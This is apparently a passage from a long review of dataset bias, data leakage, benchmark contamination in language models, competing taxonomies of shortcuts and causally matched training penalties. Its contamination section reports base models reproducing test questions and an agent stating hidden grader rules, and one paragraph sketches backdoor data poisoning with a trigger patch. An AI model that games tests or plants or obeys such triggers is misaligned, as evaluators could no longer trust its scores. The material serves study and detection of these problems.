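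| Class | Error | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Fitting scaling or similar preprocessing on all rows | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Selection | Keeping the best of ten model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| | Keeping the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |
| | Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Memorisation | Training on copies of evaluation rows | +0.001 to +0.073 |
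| Boundary | Testing on random rows when the task is to predict the future | +0.023 |

Roth gives 0.005 as the limit for estimation errors. The −0.007 comes from a chain of three preprocessing steps, where the leaky version scored slightly worse than the clean one. These errors matter little because a column's average contains no labels and hardly changes when the test rows are included, although textbooks warn about them more than about anything else in the table.

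"Selection" here means choosing among models, not how cases enter a dataset. The 0.040 may reflect real improvement as well as luck, because Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, and the best of ten is often a better model. Roth used the gain from picking among seeds to estimate luck, assuming that models differing only in their seed are equally good. By this estimate, luck explained 88% of the gain with 2,000 rows and 10% with 10,000. Choosing among configurations still added 0.039 at the larger size, but most of that was a real difference between models.

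The 0.045 gain from picking the best seed is probably too high as a general guide. In a follow-up on 1,965 datasets, keeping the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which reaches the same solution from any seed. Roth does not reconcile the two results. The gain also shrinks with more data, to 0.005 at 10,000 rows.

The effect of duplicates depends on how well a model can memorise individual rows. Roth measures the effect as the average change in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, the figure was 0.37 for naive Bayes (which keeps only a summary of each class), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for unrestricted decision trees. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 1.01, because the nearest neighbour of a duplicated test row is its own copy. The gap in AUC inflation between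 decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 with 5% duplication to 0.064 with 30%.

For the boundary class, Roth compared random splits with splits that trained the model on earlier rows and tested it on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. The average effect of 0.023 comes from only 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the effect was positive in 57% of them. The largest effect, for credit-card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data. On 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices should help little in predicting future ones, the average was −0.006.

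Sharma's experiment, with eight datasets and three kinds of model, supports most of this ordering. Scaling all the data together changed AUC by −0.01 percentage points, and filling in missing values with the overall median changed it by −0.11. Target encoding added 2.42 points, selecting features on all the data added 1.93, and duplicates added 1.52. Duplicates again raised AUC more for random forests (2.55) than for logistic regression (0.65). The feature selection figure is partly due to the design, because Sharma added at least 150 columns of noise to each dataset, which made chance correlations more likely. Roth found an effect of only 0.001 for feature selection on ordinary tables and 0.018 on tables with more than one feature for every ten rows.

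Filling in missing values with a median uses no labels, but a more elaborate method that uses the outcome to guess them can carry test labels into the features, much as target encoding does. The damage also grows with the amount of missing data. These two factors may explain why the civil-war studies seem to contradict the small effect of preprocessing. Filling in missing values was the error in the first of those studies and the source of the error in two more.

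Target encoding also fits poorly into Roth's scheme. Its mechanism is an estimation error, because it fits a statistic on all the data, but Roth classifies it under selection because it added 0.021. The claim that mechanism predicts size becomes partly circular when an exception is moved to the class whose size it matches. The correct remedy, computing the encoding within each training fold, still follows from the mechanism.

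The experiment also leaves out features that only someone who knows the subject would recognise as illegitimate, such as the hypertension drugs. Its ranking therefore mostly concerns leaked evaluation, and a leaked feature can do more damage than anything in the table. Both Roth and Sharma inserted the errors themselves, used mainly classical models and tested only tabular data with two classes. It is still unknown whether the ranking holds for images, text or large neural networks.

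### Test questions in training data

Language models train on so much text that it often includes the questions later used to test them. This is called *benchmark contamination*, and it is hard to detect when developers keep their training data private.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found a fairly direct way to see it. They gave four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test. Qin, Xie and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, with any answer options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt:

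| Model | HumanEval (code) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% |

ERNIE reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the coding problems. On one of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande, matches can occur without leakage because the test consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, and a model given one sentence can often produce the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of that test.

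A low percentage does not show that a model is free of leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE's percentage on HumanEval+ was only 6.1%, presumably because the rule requires the exact reference solution from that version.

When Qin, Xie and colleagues gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh and doesn't estimate true ability. For example, ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100 to 3.7, although it could surely solve some of those problems without having seen them.

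The same team also studied an agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests checked four vocal ranges that the instructions never mentioned. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges. When it worked on 63 tasks in the ordinary way, it appeared to state hidden rules in nine, according to an automatic judge, compared with one for its predecessor.

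Besides letting a model memorise some test answers, contamination can raise its accuracy on questions from the same benchmark that it has not seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on half the questions of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those questions and the unseen half. Training on rewritten versions of the questions raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies, while training on texts that merely resembled them had almost no effect.

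Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed flat. The model had therefore learned something that worked on new MuSR questions but apparently nowhere else. This resembles a shortcut, though the experiment did not identify the cue. TrueDetective is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, and a test that hard might not detect a real improvement.

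Rewritten questions are common in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems they examined from CodeForces, a programming competition. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's training data, an error that Olmo 3's developers have since fixed. Equivalents made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, but training on data with that proportion of equivalents raised accuracy on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

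### Repairing the split, the features or the test

Most fixes for data leakage change how researchers evaluate a model, while debiasing methods such as balancing change what the model learns. Balancing the training data would not correct a score that is too high because someone picked the best of ten results. If images from one patient are in both the training and test sets, the fix is to split the data by patient. If the model will be used to predict the future, it should be trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The score usually falls after these fixes because leakage had inflated it.

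For that error the repair is *nested validation*, which keeps the choice of model away from the data that scores it:

1. Set aside one part of the data as the outer test set.
2. Split the rest again, and use these inner splits to choose the features, settings and model.
3. Train the chosen model on all the data outside the outer test set, and score it once on that set.
4. Repeat with a different outer test set each time, and average the scores.

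Nested validation would not have caught the patient IDs in the KDD Cup, because they were just as predictive in every part of the data. Fixing a leak requires removing the leaked feature and retraining the model. The model loses only accuracy that it could never have achieved in ordinary use, whereas a model that ignores the background in bird photographs can become somewhat less accurate in ordinary use.

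But deleting the information can leave a trace. For another contest in 2008, on predicting pneumonia from hospital records, the organisers deleted every pneumonia code. Patients who had no other condition were left with blank records, so a blank record became a sign of pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, estimated that the trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, more than the runner-up's 0.83. Their full model scored 0.88. It did equally well without a feature designed to exploit the trace, because software that built features automatically had probably found it. A modeller could easily have used the leak without knowing. One warning sign was that the AUC of a logistic regression jumped from 0.80 to 0.88 when it treated the number of codes as a category instead of a quantity.

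Rosset and colleagues recommend keeping only data recorded before the moment of prediction, which removes such traces along with the original leak but requires reliable dates. When some of them tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products, they had past sales figures but only current versions of the companies' websites. Some sites mentioned Websphere, an IBM product, because the company had already bought it. The researchers deleted the obvious product names by hand, knowing that subtler clues might remain.

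Contamination is harder to fix in language models, because re-splitting a benchmark doesn't help once the model has trained on all of it. Developers can filter test questions out of the training data, but the filters mostly look for matching text. Among the rewritten duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed, the best single filter removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 0.6% of those for MBPP. Once a model has been trained, the remaining option is to write new test questions, which work until they also enter training data.

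## Later taxonomies compared with the 2011 framework

Torralba and Efros's 2011 list does not include leakage or annotation artifacts. Most later researchers built new taxonomies instead of adding these types to the list. They started from other questions, such as what will change once people use the model, or whether a correlation also exists outside the dataset. The same shortcut therefore has different names in different taxonomies, and similar names can mean different things.

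### What the model has learned

Geirhos and colleagues sort the decision rules a model could learn by the tests that each rule passes:

| Type of rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Systematically different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | | |
| Overfitting solution | Works | Fails | |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works |

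In the task of telling stars from moons, answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is a non-solution, because both shapes contain white pixels. Position and the number of white pixels are both shortcuts. The number of white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars.

An ordinary test set cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution, because its pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Testing on shapes of random sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. Whether researchers recognise a shortcut therefore depends on which tests they think to run. It also depends on which solution they intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no unified formal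 definition of a shortcut feature. It argues that core features and noise can be defined directly, but a feature is a shortcut only in comparison with another feature.

This scheme groups a background, a hospital marker and a negation word together if a model relies on them, so it does not help identify where they came from. Geirhos and colleagues discuss origins separately, and one of the origins they name has little to do with how people collected the data. A standard network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real property of elephants, and the network's mistake is to ignore shape. The 2011 biases all concern the training data, which is one of four influences Geirhos and colleagues list on what a network learns, along with its architecture, loss function and optimisation method.

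### What changes between training and use

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify the differences between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The first step is to decide whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To test this, they imagine editing the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image is the cause. Editing a photograph of a mole could change whether a doctor labels it "suspicious" from the photograph, but it would not change a biopsy result.

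They then ask which part of the process differs:

| Shift | Direction | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Image causes label | P(Z) | Age, sex, diet |
| Annotation | Image causes label | P(Y \| X) | Grading scale, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | Label causes image | P(Y) | Balance of sick and healthy patients |
| Manifestation | Label causes image | P(Z \| Y) | How a disease appears in the body |
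| Acquisition | Either | P(X \| Z) | Scanner, resolution, protocol |

Including Z separates a change in patients' bodies from a change in how scanners depict the same bodies. Both alter the images, but standardising the images could correct only the second. The five shifts correspond roughly to what machine-learning researchers call covariate, concept, target, conditional and domain shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) mostly uses these general names and calls concept shift the hardest, because the relation the model must learn has changed. Castro and colleagues likewise see no clear solution for annotation shift without further assumptions, and suggest that some relabelling may be necessary.

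Castro and colleagues classify selection separately, by what determines whether a case enters the dataset. If cases enter at random, there is no bias. If entry depends on the image, the result resembles population shift or acquisition shift, and if it depends on the label, the result resembles prevalence shift. They list a spurious association as the result only when entry depends on both. The 2011 term "selection bias" covers all three kinds of biased selection. Balancing the classes in a training set, a common remedy, also counts as selection under this classification, because it makes entry depend on the label and so creates a prevalence shift.

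The five shifts describe shortcuts less well, because they are differences between training and later use, whereas a shortcut depends on a correlation within the training data. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses the scheme to test medical models, counts image markings as part of acquisition shift. But a hospital's marker becomes a shortcut only if disease rates also differ between hospitals, and neither "acquisition" nor "prevalence" alone describes that combination.

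### Where the correlation began

The division between world-induced and sampling-induced correlations comes from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which also divides the sampling-induced kind into *accidental* and *intentional*. Most are accidental, such as those caused by careless web scraping. Intentional ones are used in watermarks that show who owns a model, in datasets built to study shortcuts, and in *data poisoning*. In one kind of poisoning, an attacker adds a small coloured patch to some training images and labels them all "horse". The trained model then classifies images with the patch as horses but otherwise behaves normally.

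Intent affects how easy the cue is to find, although it does not change the statistics. The makers of a research dataset normally document the cue they planted, while an attacker has good reason to hide it. Tests on ordinary images will not reveal the attacker's patch.

A correlation can also have mixed origins. The paper uses birds and their habitats as its main example of a world-induced correlation, but Waterbirds is a dataset built for research, which makes its correlation sampling-induced and intentional. Both descriptions are reasonable. Suppose 80% of all photographs of waterbirds show water, but 95% of those in a dataset do. The collection process has then strengthened an existing correlation. A random sample would bring the share back to 80%, not to the 50% that would make the background uninformative if landbirds were also split evenly.

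At a high level, the paper traces every sampling-induced correlation to selection bias. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) similarly say that spurious correlations often stem from selection biases, including limited data, imbalanced groups and sampling noise. This use of the term is much broader than in 2011, and it groups together correlations that respond differently to more data. If ten labelled pictures have 10,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the label, each as likely to be present as absent, about ten of the features will match the label in all ten pictures by chance (10,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 10). With twenty pictures, the expected number falls to about 0.01. More data of the same kind therefore removes coincidences, but it would preserve a correlation that comes from how people chose the pictures.

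The two papers also disagree about what counts as spurious. Ye and colleagues' definition requires the cue to appear with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this excludes perfect correlations, which can also be spurious. The objection is sound, because in the early COVID-19 datasets the source of an image matched the diagnosis exactly but was not evidence of disease.

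### What differs between groups

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, developed the scheme that contains annotation disparities. It compares groups within the training data, defined by an attribute A such as sex, race or location. They divide the image into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reveal the group. A dataset is unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

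or, in the notation of independence, Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z. Once the disease features are known, the group features say nothing more about the label. There are three main ways to violate this condition:

- **Prevalence disparity:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Presentation disparity:** the same disease looks different in different groups.
- **Annotation disparity:** similar patients in different groups receive different labels.

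The pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH illustrate the condition. Suppose that, at both hospitals, a shadow is four times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. By Bayes' rule, an image with the shadow has a 68% chance of showing pneumonia if it is from Mount Sinai and a 5% chance if it is from NIH. The hospital marker adds information beyond the shadow, so the dataset is biased.

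If every image instead contained a decisive sign of pneumonia or its absence, the marker would add no information. The dataset would then count as unbiased, even though the marker and the disease correlated as strongly as before. Waterbirds is close to this situation, so under this definition, a network's reliance on the background is a fault of the network, not the dataset. The condition therefore describes what an ideal model would learn, and real models can take shortcuts that it does not cover.

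Jones and colleagues add the ethical question of whether a model *should* use the link between group and label. As a rough guide, they suggest asking whether the link would remain in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. The answer can differ between two prevalence disparities. Age is a genuine risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model may use signs of age in a brain scan. But if patients of different races have unequal access to a skin clinic, the clinic's data can misrepresent how common skin cancer is in each group.

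They give similar pairs for the other two types. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of natural differences in tissue, while patients in two regions may look different on ultrasound because one region refers them later. Doctors may reasonably consider age when choosing between osteoporosis and similar diagnoses, but software that extracts labels from medical reports should not be less accurate in one language. According to Jones and colleagues, observational data alone cannot distinguish the causal structures in each pair. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method of reducing bias makes causal and ethical assumptions, whether or not its users state them.

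### Forms of cue and gaps in the records

*UNMASK* sorts cues in text by their form. It prompts a language model to suggest patterns that might be shortcuts and to tag each one as lexical, structural or relational. The word "never" is a lexical cue, and length and the number of items in a list are structural cues. Relational cues presumably compare two texts, for example by how many words they share. Tagging made the suggestions more varied, but no later stage of the method uses the tags.

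Form still matters for detection. In the RewardBench 2 subset where length and formatting marked the rejected answers, nine of the ten strongest features were not lexical, so a search for telltale words would have missed them. *UNMASK* also misses some cues, such as topic and style, because each of its patterns has to be a simple rule that a computer can check.

A cue's form does not show whether a model uses it. One pattern in MultiNLI combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of 10 with its label, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone with contradiction, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pattern.

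*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies AI agents that store and later retrieve past experiences. It distinguishes *explicit confounding*, where the data include the common cause, from *unmeasured confounding*, where they do not, and adds collider bias as a third type. For example, the task of heating food makes an agent retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may learn to go there whenever a memory mentions a microwave.

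The paper's useful addition is the distinction between recorded and unrecorded common causes. Recording a confounder moves it from the second type to the first, and researchers can match or balance cases only on variables they have. But the paper's procedure identifies unmeasured confounding largely by elimination, which is risky because a hidden cause and a selection effect can produce identical counts. The paper also states that each type requires its own approach to detection and correction, although its correction method works the same way on all three types and reduced all of them.

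### Three shortcuts under every scheme

The table applies each scheme to the background in bird photographs, a hospital's marker on X-rays, and negation words in datasets where people wrote the hypotheses. Several entries require some interpretation, especially where a scheme designed for medicine is applied to birds or text.

| Scheme | Bird and background | Hospital marker | Negation word |
|---|---|---|---|
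| Torralba and Efros | Selection, capture or negative-set bias | Capture bias plus selection bias | No clear type |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shortcut, if a model uses it | Shortcut, if a model uses it | Shortcut, if a model uses it |
| Castro and colleagues | Manifestation shift | Acquisition shift plus prevalence shift | Manifestation shift |
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | World-induced in nature; sampling-induced and intentional in Waterbirds | Sampling-induced and accidental | Sampling-induced and accidental |
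| Jones and colleagues | Prevalence disparity | Prevalence disparity, probably with annotation disparity | No clear type; closest to presentation disparity |
| *UNMASK* | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Lexical |
| *The Trap of Trajectory* | Confounding in nature; no type in Waterbirds | Explicit confounding, if the records name the hospital | No type |

Castro and colleagues would class the background as a manifestation shift if Z stands for the whole scene, because the label "waterbird" goes with a different mix of scenes in the test set than in training. Jones and colleagues would instead compare the backgrounds and call the difference a prevalence disparity, because 85% of the training pictures with water show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with land. Both terms describe the same table of counts, grouped by label for the manifestation shift and by background for the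 prevalence disparity.

Negation words in SNLI are an annotation artifact, which is easy to confuse with "annotation shift" because of the name. Annotation shift means that people would give the same text a different label. SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label caused the text. New writers with other habits would express contradiction differently, which is a manifestation shift. The scheme of Jones and colleagues fits less well because it separates group features from features of the condition, and the word "not" can be both a writer's habit and part of the meaning.

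The last row has two gaps because *The Trap of Trajectory* counts a correlation as spurious only if no chain of causes leads from one variable to the other. This definition excludes two of the best-known shortcuts. In Waterbirds the label determined the background, and in SNLI the label led workers to write "not".

### Overlaps, splits and gaps in the 2011 list

The bird background fits three of the 2011 types. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists background under capture bias, along with lighting and position. A collection that favours birds on lakes has selection bias. Torralba and Efros give a boat example with the same structure under negative-set bias. Their paper is inconsistent about the boundary between capture bias and selection bias. Early on it describes differences such as urban versus rural scenes, or professional versus amateur photographs, as "capture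 biases", but it later lists street scenes and nature scenes under selection bias.

This overlap matters because each of the three names has its own remedy, and some of those remedies do not suit this case. Flipping a picture of a duck on a lake leaves the duck on the lake. Adding pictures of empty lakes would help only partly, as with the boats, because a model could still reject a duck on land.

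Later taxonomies split other 2011 types into separate categories. Label bias becomes annotation shift when the labelling rules differ between training and use, and annotation disparity when the rules differ between groups in the training data. Neither term applies if annotators choose between "grass" and "lawn" at random, in the same proportions everywhere. The labels are then noisy, but the noise gives a model no shortcut to learn.

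None of the later schemes has a separate category for negative-set bias, perhaps in part because they mostly assume a fixed set of classes, in which "no pneumonia" is a class like any other. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital but less so for a car detector, whose negatives should represent everything except cars. Negative-set bias is still a useful category in medicine, as the early COVID-19 datasets show. Under the later schemes, their borrowed negatives would count as a mixture of acquisition and prevalence differences, which is accurate but leaves out that the controls came from another source.

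World-induced correlations are the largest gap in the 2011 list. A random sample of bird photographs would have no selection bias, and its photographers need not have any unusual habits, but most of the waterbirds would still be on or near water. Torralba and Efros wanted datasets to represent the visual world, and a dataset that does will reproduce the world's correlations. Their list does not cover whether a model should use them.

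The list also includes biases that are not enough to produce a shortcut. Capture bias cannot do so alone, and selection bias may only narrow the range of pictures. Classifying the hospital marker as "capture bias" omits the difference in disease rates between hospitals, the condition that Zech and colleagues removed in their balanced group.

### Exclusive, exhaustive and assignable

A good classification puts each case in one category, has a category for every case, and relies on information that its users can get. None of the schemes does all three:

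| Scheme | One category per case | A category for every case | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros | No | No | How the team collected and labelled the data |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Yes, for a given set of tests | Yes, for decision rules | Tests on different data, and a decision about what is intended |
| Castro and colleagues | No, shifts can combine | Most changes between training and use | The causal direction and detailed records |
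| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | No, origins can mix | Yes, for spurious correlations | What the correlation is outside the dataset |
| Jones and colleagues | No, disparities can combine | No | The causal structure, and an ethical judgement |
| *UNMASK* | No | No | The text |
| *The Trap of Trajectory* | Only if its causal graph is right | No | A causal graph of the recorded variables |

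Overlap between types is a fairly minor fault, because real datasets often have several problems at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a powerful research scanner and then used in ordinary clinics. This case involves acquisition shift and population shift, and both need attention. Overlap in the 2011 list is more troublesome when it comes from vague definitions, as when a single background fits three types.

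The gaps have different causes. Jones and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive and that real datasets may contain several fair and unfair links at once. They know of no image-analysis method that can handle both kinds together. The division of correlations into world-induced and sampling-induced covers every case, partly because "sampling-induced" is so broad. Someone who learns that a correlation is sampling-induced still has to find out whether it came from the choice of hospitals, the labelling or chance. None of the schemes has a category for scores inflated by reporting the best of ten results, since no cue is involved.

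The schemes differ most clearly in the information they require. Classifying "never" as a word is easy but gives little guidance on how to repair the dataset. Categories that help more with repair require information that a finished dataset often lacks. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend first gathering records of who the patients were, how they entered the study, which devices produced the images and how annotators labelled them. Even with good records, the causal direction may be unclear. A label taken from a radiologist's report looks like an effect of the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on a blood test.

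Identifying a world-induced correlation requires information from outside the dataset. Checking whether waterbirds appear on water 80% or 95% of the time, for example, requires another sample of photographs, which may have its own biases. The answer can also depend on which population is meant. Hospitals differ in their markers and in their pneumonia rates, so the marker correlates with pneumonia across hospitals but not within a single hospital that uses one marker for everyone.

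### The case for keeping the 2011 list

The main advantage of the 2011 list is that each type of bias corresponds to a step in building a dataset: choosing sources, taking pictures, assigning labels and deciding what to include as negatives. A team that identifies the type of bias therefore knows which step it can change.

"Prevalence disparity" describes the statistics more precisely than the 2011 terms but is less helpful for identifying which step to change. A higher rate of pneumonia among one hospital's images could arise because researchers pooled hospitals with different kinds of patients, because labelling software counted possible cases as positive, or because most of the healthy controls came from elsewhere. In the 2011 framework these are selection, label and negative-set bias, and each calls for a change to a different step. Relabelling, for example, would correct only the label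 bias.

A team building a dataset can also go through the list before training any model, and it already has most of the information it needs because it is making the decisions itself. People who download a finished dataset will find the list harder to apply, since they may not know how its makers chose the images. The scheme of Geirhos and colleagues becomes useful only once there is a model to test.

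Identifying which step to change does not guarantee that the change will be enough. More careful sampling cannot remove a correlation that exists in the world, so the team would have to deliberately collect unusual cases, such as ducks on grass, or alter the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that changes to a dataset can address both world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. A team that used the 2011 list only to make its dataset more representative would miss the world-induced ones.

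The list also needs another step for datasets in which people or language models create the examples. Torralba and Efros dealt with photographs that existed before annotators labelled them, whereas SNLI's workers wrote the hypotheses themselves. The instructions given to those workers are as easy to change as a search term or a camera angle, but none of the four types would prompt anyone to check them.

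## Causal structure and the choice of remedy

The 2011 list helps a team choose which step of data collection to change. Teams that can't collect new data have to change the training, usually by balancing the data or by adding a penalty that discourages the model from using the cue. These two methods are the subject of the strongest theoretical argument that the type of correlation determines the remedy. A penalty that suits a correlation created by selection can be wrong for one created by a common cause, even when the two correlations look identical in the data.

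### Two statistical conditions

Veitch and colleagues start from a simple test for shortcuts, which is to change something in the input that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Adam Sandler" (a comedy actor) with "Hugh Grant" (a romance actor) in a film review shouldn't change the predicted star rating. Write A for the attribute that shouldn't matter, here the film's genre, and X(a) for the input as it would have been if A had had the value a. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to A if

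f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what the same reviewer would have written about the same film in another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what the predictions of an invariant model look like in ordinary data. There are two possibilities:

- *Marginal condition*, f(X) ⊥ A: the predictions have the same distribution for every value of the attribute.
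- *Conditional condition*, f(X) ⊥ A | Y: the predictions have the same distribution among examples with the same label, but may differ overall.

If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the text, an invariant model satisfies the conditional condition. If the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the model satisfies the marginal condition when the correlation comes from a common cause and the conditional one when it comes from selection. The result for selection also assumes that the correlation is *purely spurious*, meaning that, given A and the part of the input that A doesn't affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

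The two conditions are usually incompatible, and on Waterbirds the choice between them greatly affects accuracy. The marginal condition requires a model to predict "waterbird" at the same rate on both backgrounds, although nearly all the waterbirds in the training set are on water. Even a model that could recognise every bird would have to misclassify at least 1,037 of the 4,795 pictures to meet this condition. Its accuracy would be 78%, barely above the 77% achieved by always predicting "landbird". The same model could satisfy the conditional condition without making any errors, because its prediction within each class would be the same on both backgrounds.

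The conditional condition also has a direct practical benefit. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for models trained on data from several sources, applies the theorem to changes in how strongly source and label correlate. If the predictions don't depend on the source once the label is known, then

accuracy = Σ P(y) × P(prediction is y | label is y)

The source doesn't appear in this formula, so accuracy stays the same however the link between source and label changes, as long as each label remains equally common.

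Veitch and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, that among invariant models, the one that does best on the training data also does best on new data where only the spurious link has changed. When the input causes the label and a confounder is present, the guarantee also requires that the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the relevant features. If the two effects interact, the relation that the model has to learn can change.

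An invariant model isn't always the most accurate one. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Because length is partly an effect of sentiment, a model that is invariant to sentiment can't fully use length to predict helpfulness, even though doing so would improve its predictions in every setting.

### Following the paths

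Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive such conditions for four types of correlation. The *causal features*, written X_c, are the part of the input that determines the label, such as the shape of a bird. A model should use X_c and ignore A, so its predictions should satisfy every independence condition that X_c satisfies.

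To find these conditions, we can trace every path between X_c and A in the causal graph. One path is always there, because the bird and the background both affect the picture X: X_c → X ← A. The picture is a collider, so this path creates no correlation unless someone conditions on the picture. Any other path runs through the label Y:

- **Independent.** The attribute has nothing to do with the label, so there is no other path. X_c is independent of A, with or without conditioning on Y.
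- **Causal.** The label causes the attribute, as in Waterbirds: X_c → Y → A. This is a chain, so X_c and A correlate, and conditioning on Y removes the correlation.
- **Confounded.** A common cause C affects both: X_c → Y ← C → A. The label is a collider, so X_c and A are independent. Conditioning on Y would make them correlate.
- **Selected.** Inclusion in the dataset, S, depends on both: X_c → Y → S ← A. Every example in the dataset has already met the condition S, which is a collider, so X_c and A correlate. Conditioning on Y blocks the path.

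The confounded case is the least intuitive, so here is an invented example. Book buyers write positive reviews and vote generously, while clothing buyers write negative reviews and vote sparingly. Good writing earns votes for both kinds of product and is equally common in both:

| | Marked helpful | Not marked helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Well written, positive | 900 | 100 |
| Well written, negative | 500 | 500 |
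| Poorly written, positive | 500 | 500 |
| Poorly written, negative | 100 | 900 |

Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written. But among the reviews marked helpful, 64% of the positive ones (900 of 1,400) and 83% of the negative ones (500 of 600) are well written. Negative reviews did not benefit from generous voters, so they depended more on good writing to be marked helpful. A model that judges only the writing therefore satisfies the marginal condition but violates the conditional one. A penalty that enforces the conditional condition would push the model away from writing quality, the feature it should use.

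Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence condition is valid for all four types. The marginal condition fails for the causal and selected types, and the conditional one fails for the confounded type. They also argue that a model must satisfy the conditions that X_c satisfies to keep the same error when the link between A and Y changes. Predictions that violate one of these conditions must depend on A through the image. One can then construct two datasets with the same proportions of labels, attributes and causal features but a different link between A and Y, and the model's average loss will differ between them. An algorithm that always applies the same penalty must therefore fail on some dataset.

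The theorem assumes that the relation between X_c and the label never changes. Under selection, this assumption holds only in special cases, such as when the causal features determine the label completely. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them and still use the attribute.

### The one case that differs

Kaur and colleagues' main analysis has the causal features causing the label. Reversing that arrow gives the paths X_c ← Y → A, X_c ← Y ← C → A and X_c ← Y → S ← A. In all three, the label is in the middle of a chain or a fork, so conditioning on it removes any correlation between X_c and A. This agrees with the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, and the rules for correlated attributes become:

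| Source of the correlation | Features cause the label | Label causes the features |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes the attribute | Conditional | Conditional |
| Selection | Conditional | Conditional |
| Common cause | Marginal | Conditional |

Only one cell differs, so the distinction between confounding and selection changes the penalty only when the input causes the label. A disease causes its signs on an X-ray, so a correlation between hospital and diagnosis calls for the conditional penalty whether it came from selection or from a common cause.

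Some disagreements about causal structure also don't change which rule in the table applies. Veitch and colleagues treat the label in MultiNLI as the cause of the text, whereas in Kaur and colleagues' graph the causal features determine the label, which then leads to negation words. The conditional rule applies to both graphs. The exceptional cell matters mainly for labels that people assign after reading or looking at something, such as votes on reviews. Kaur and colleagues also put online comments in that cell, because they expect a common cause to link mentions of demographic groups with toxicity ratings.

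### Testing matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty by measuring the distance between two distributions of predictions, using a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

loss = usual loss + λ × penalty

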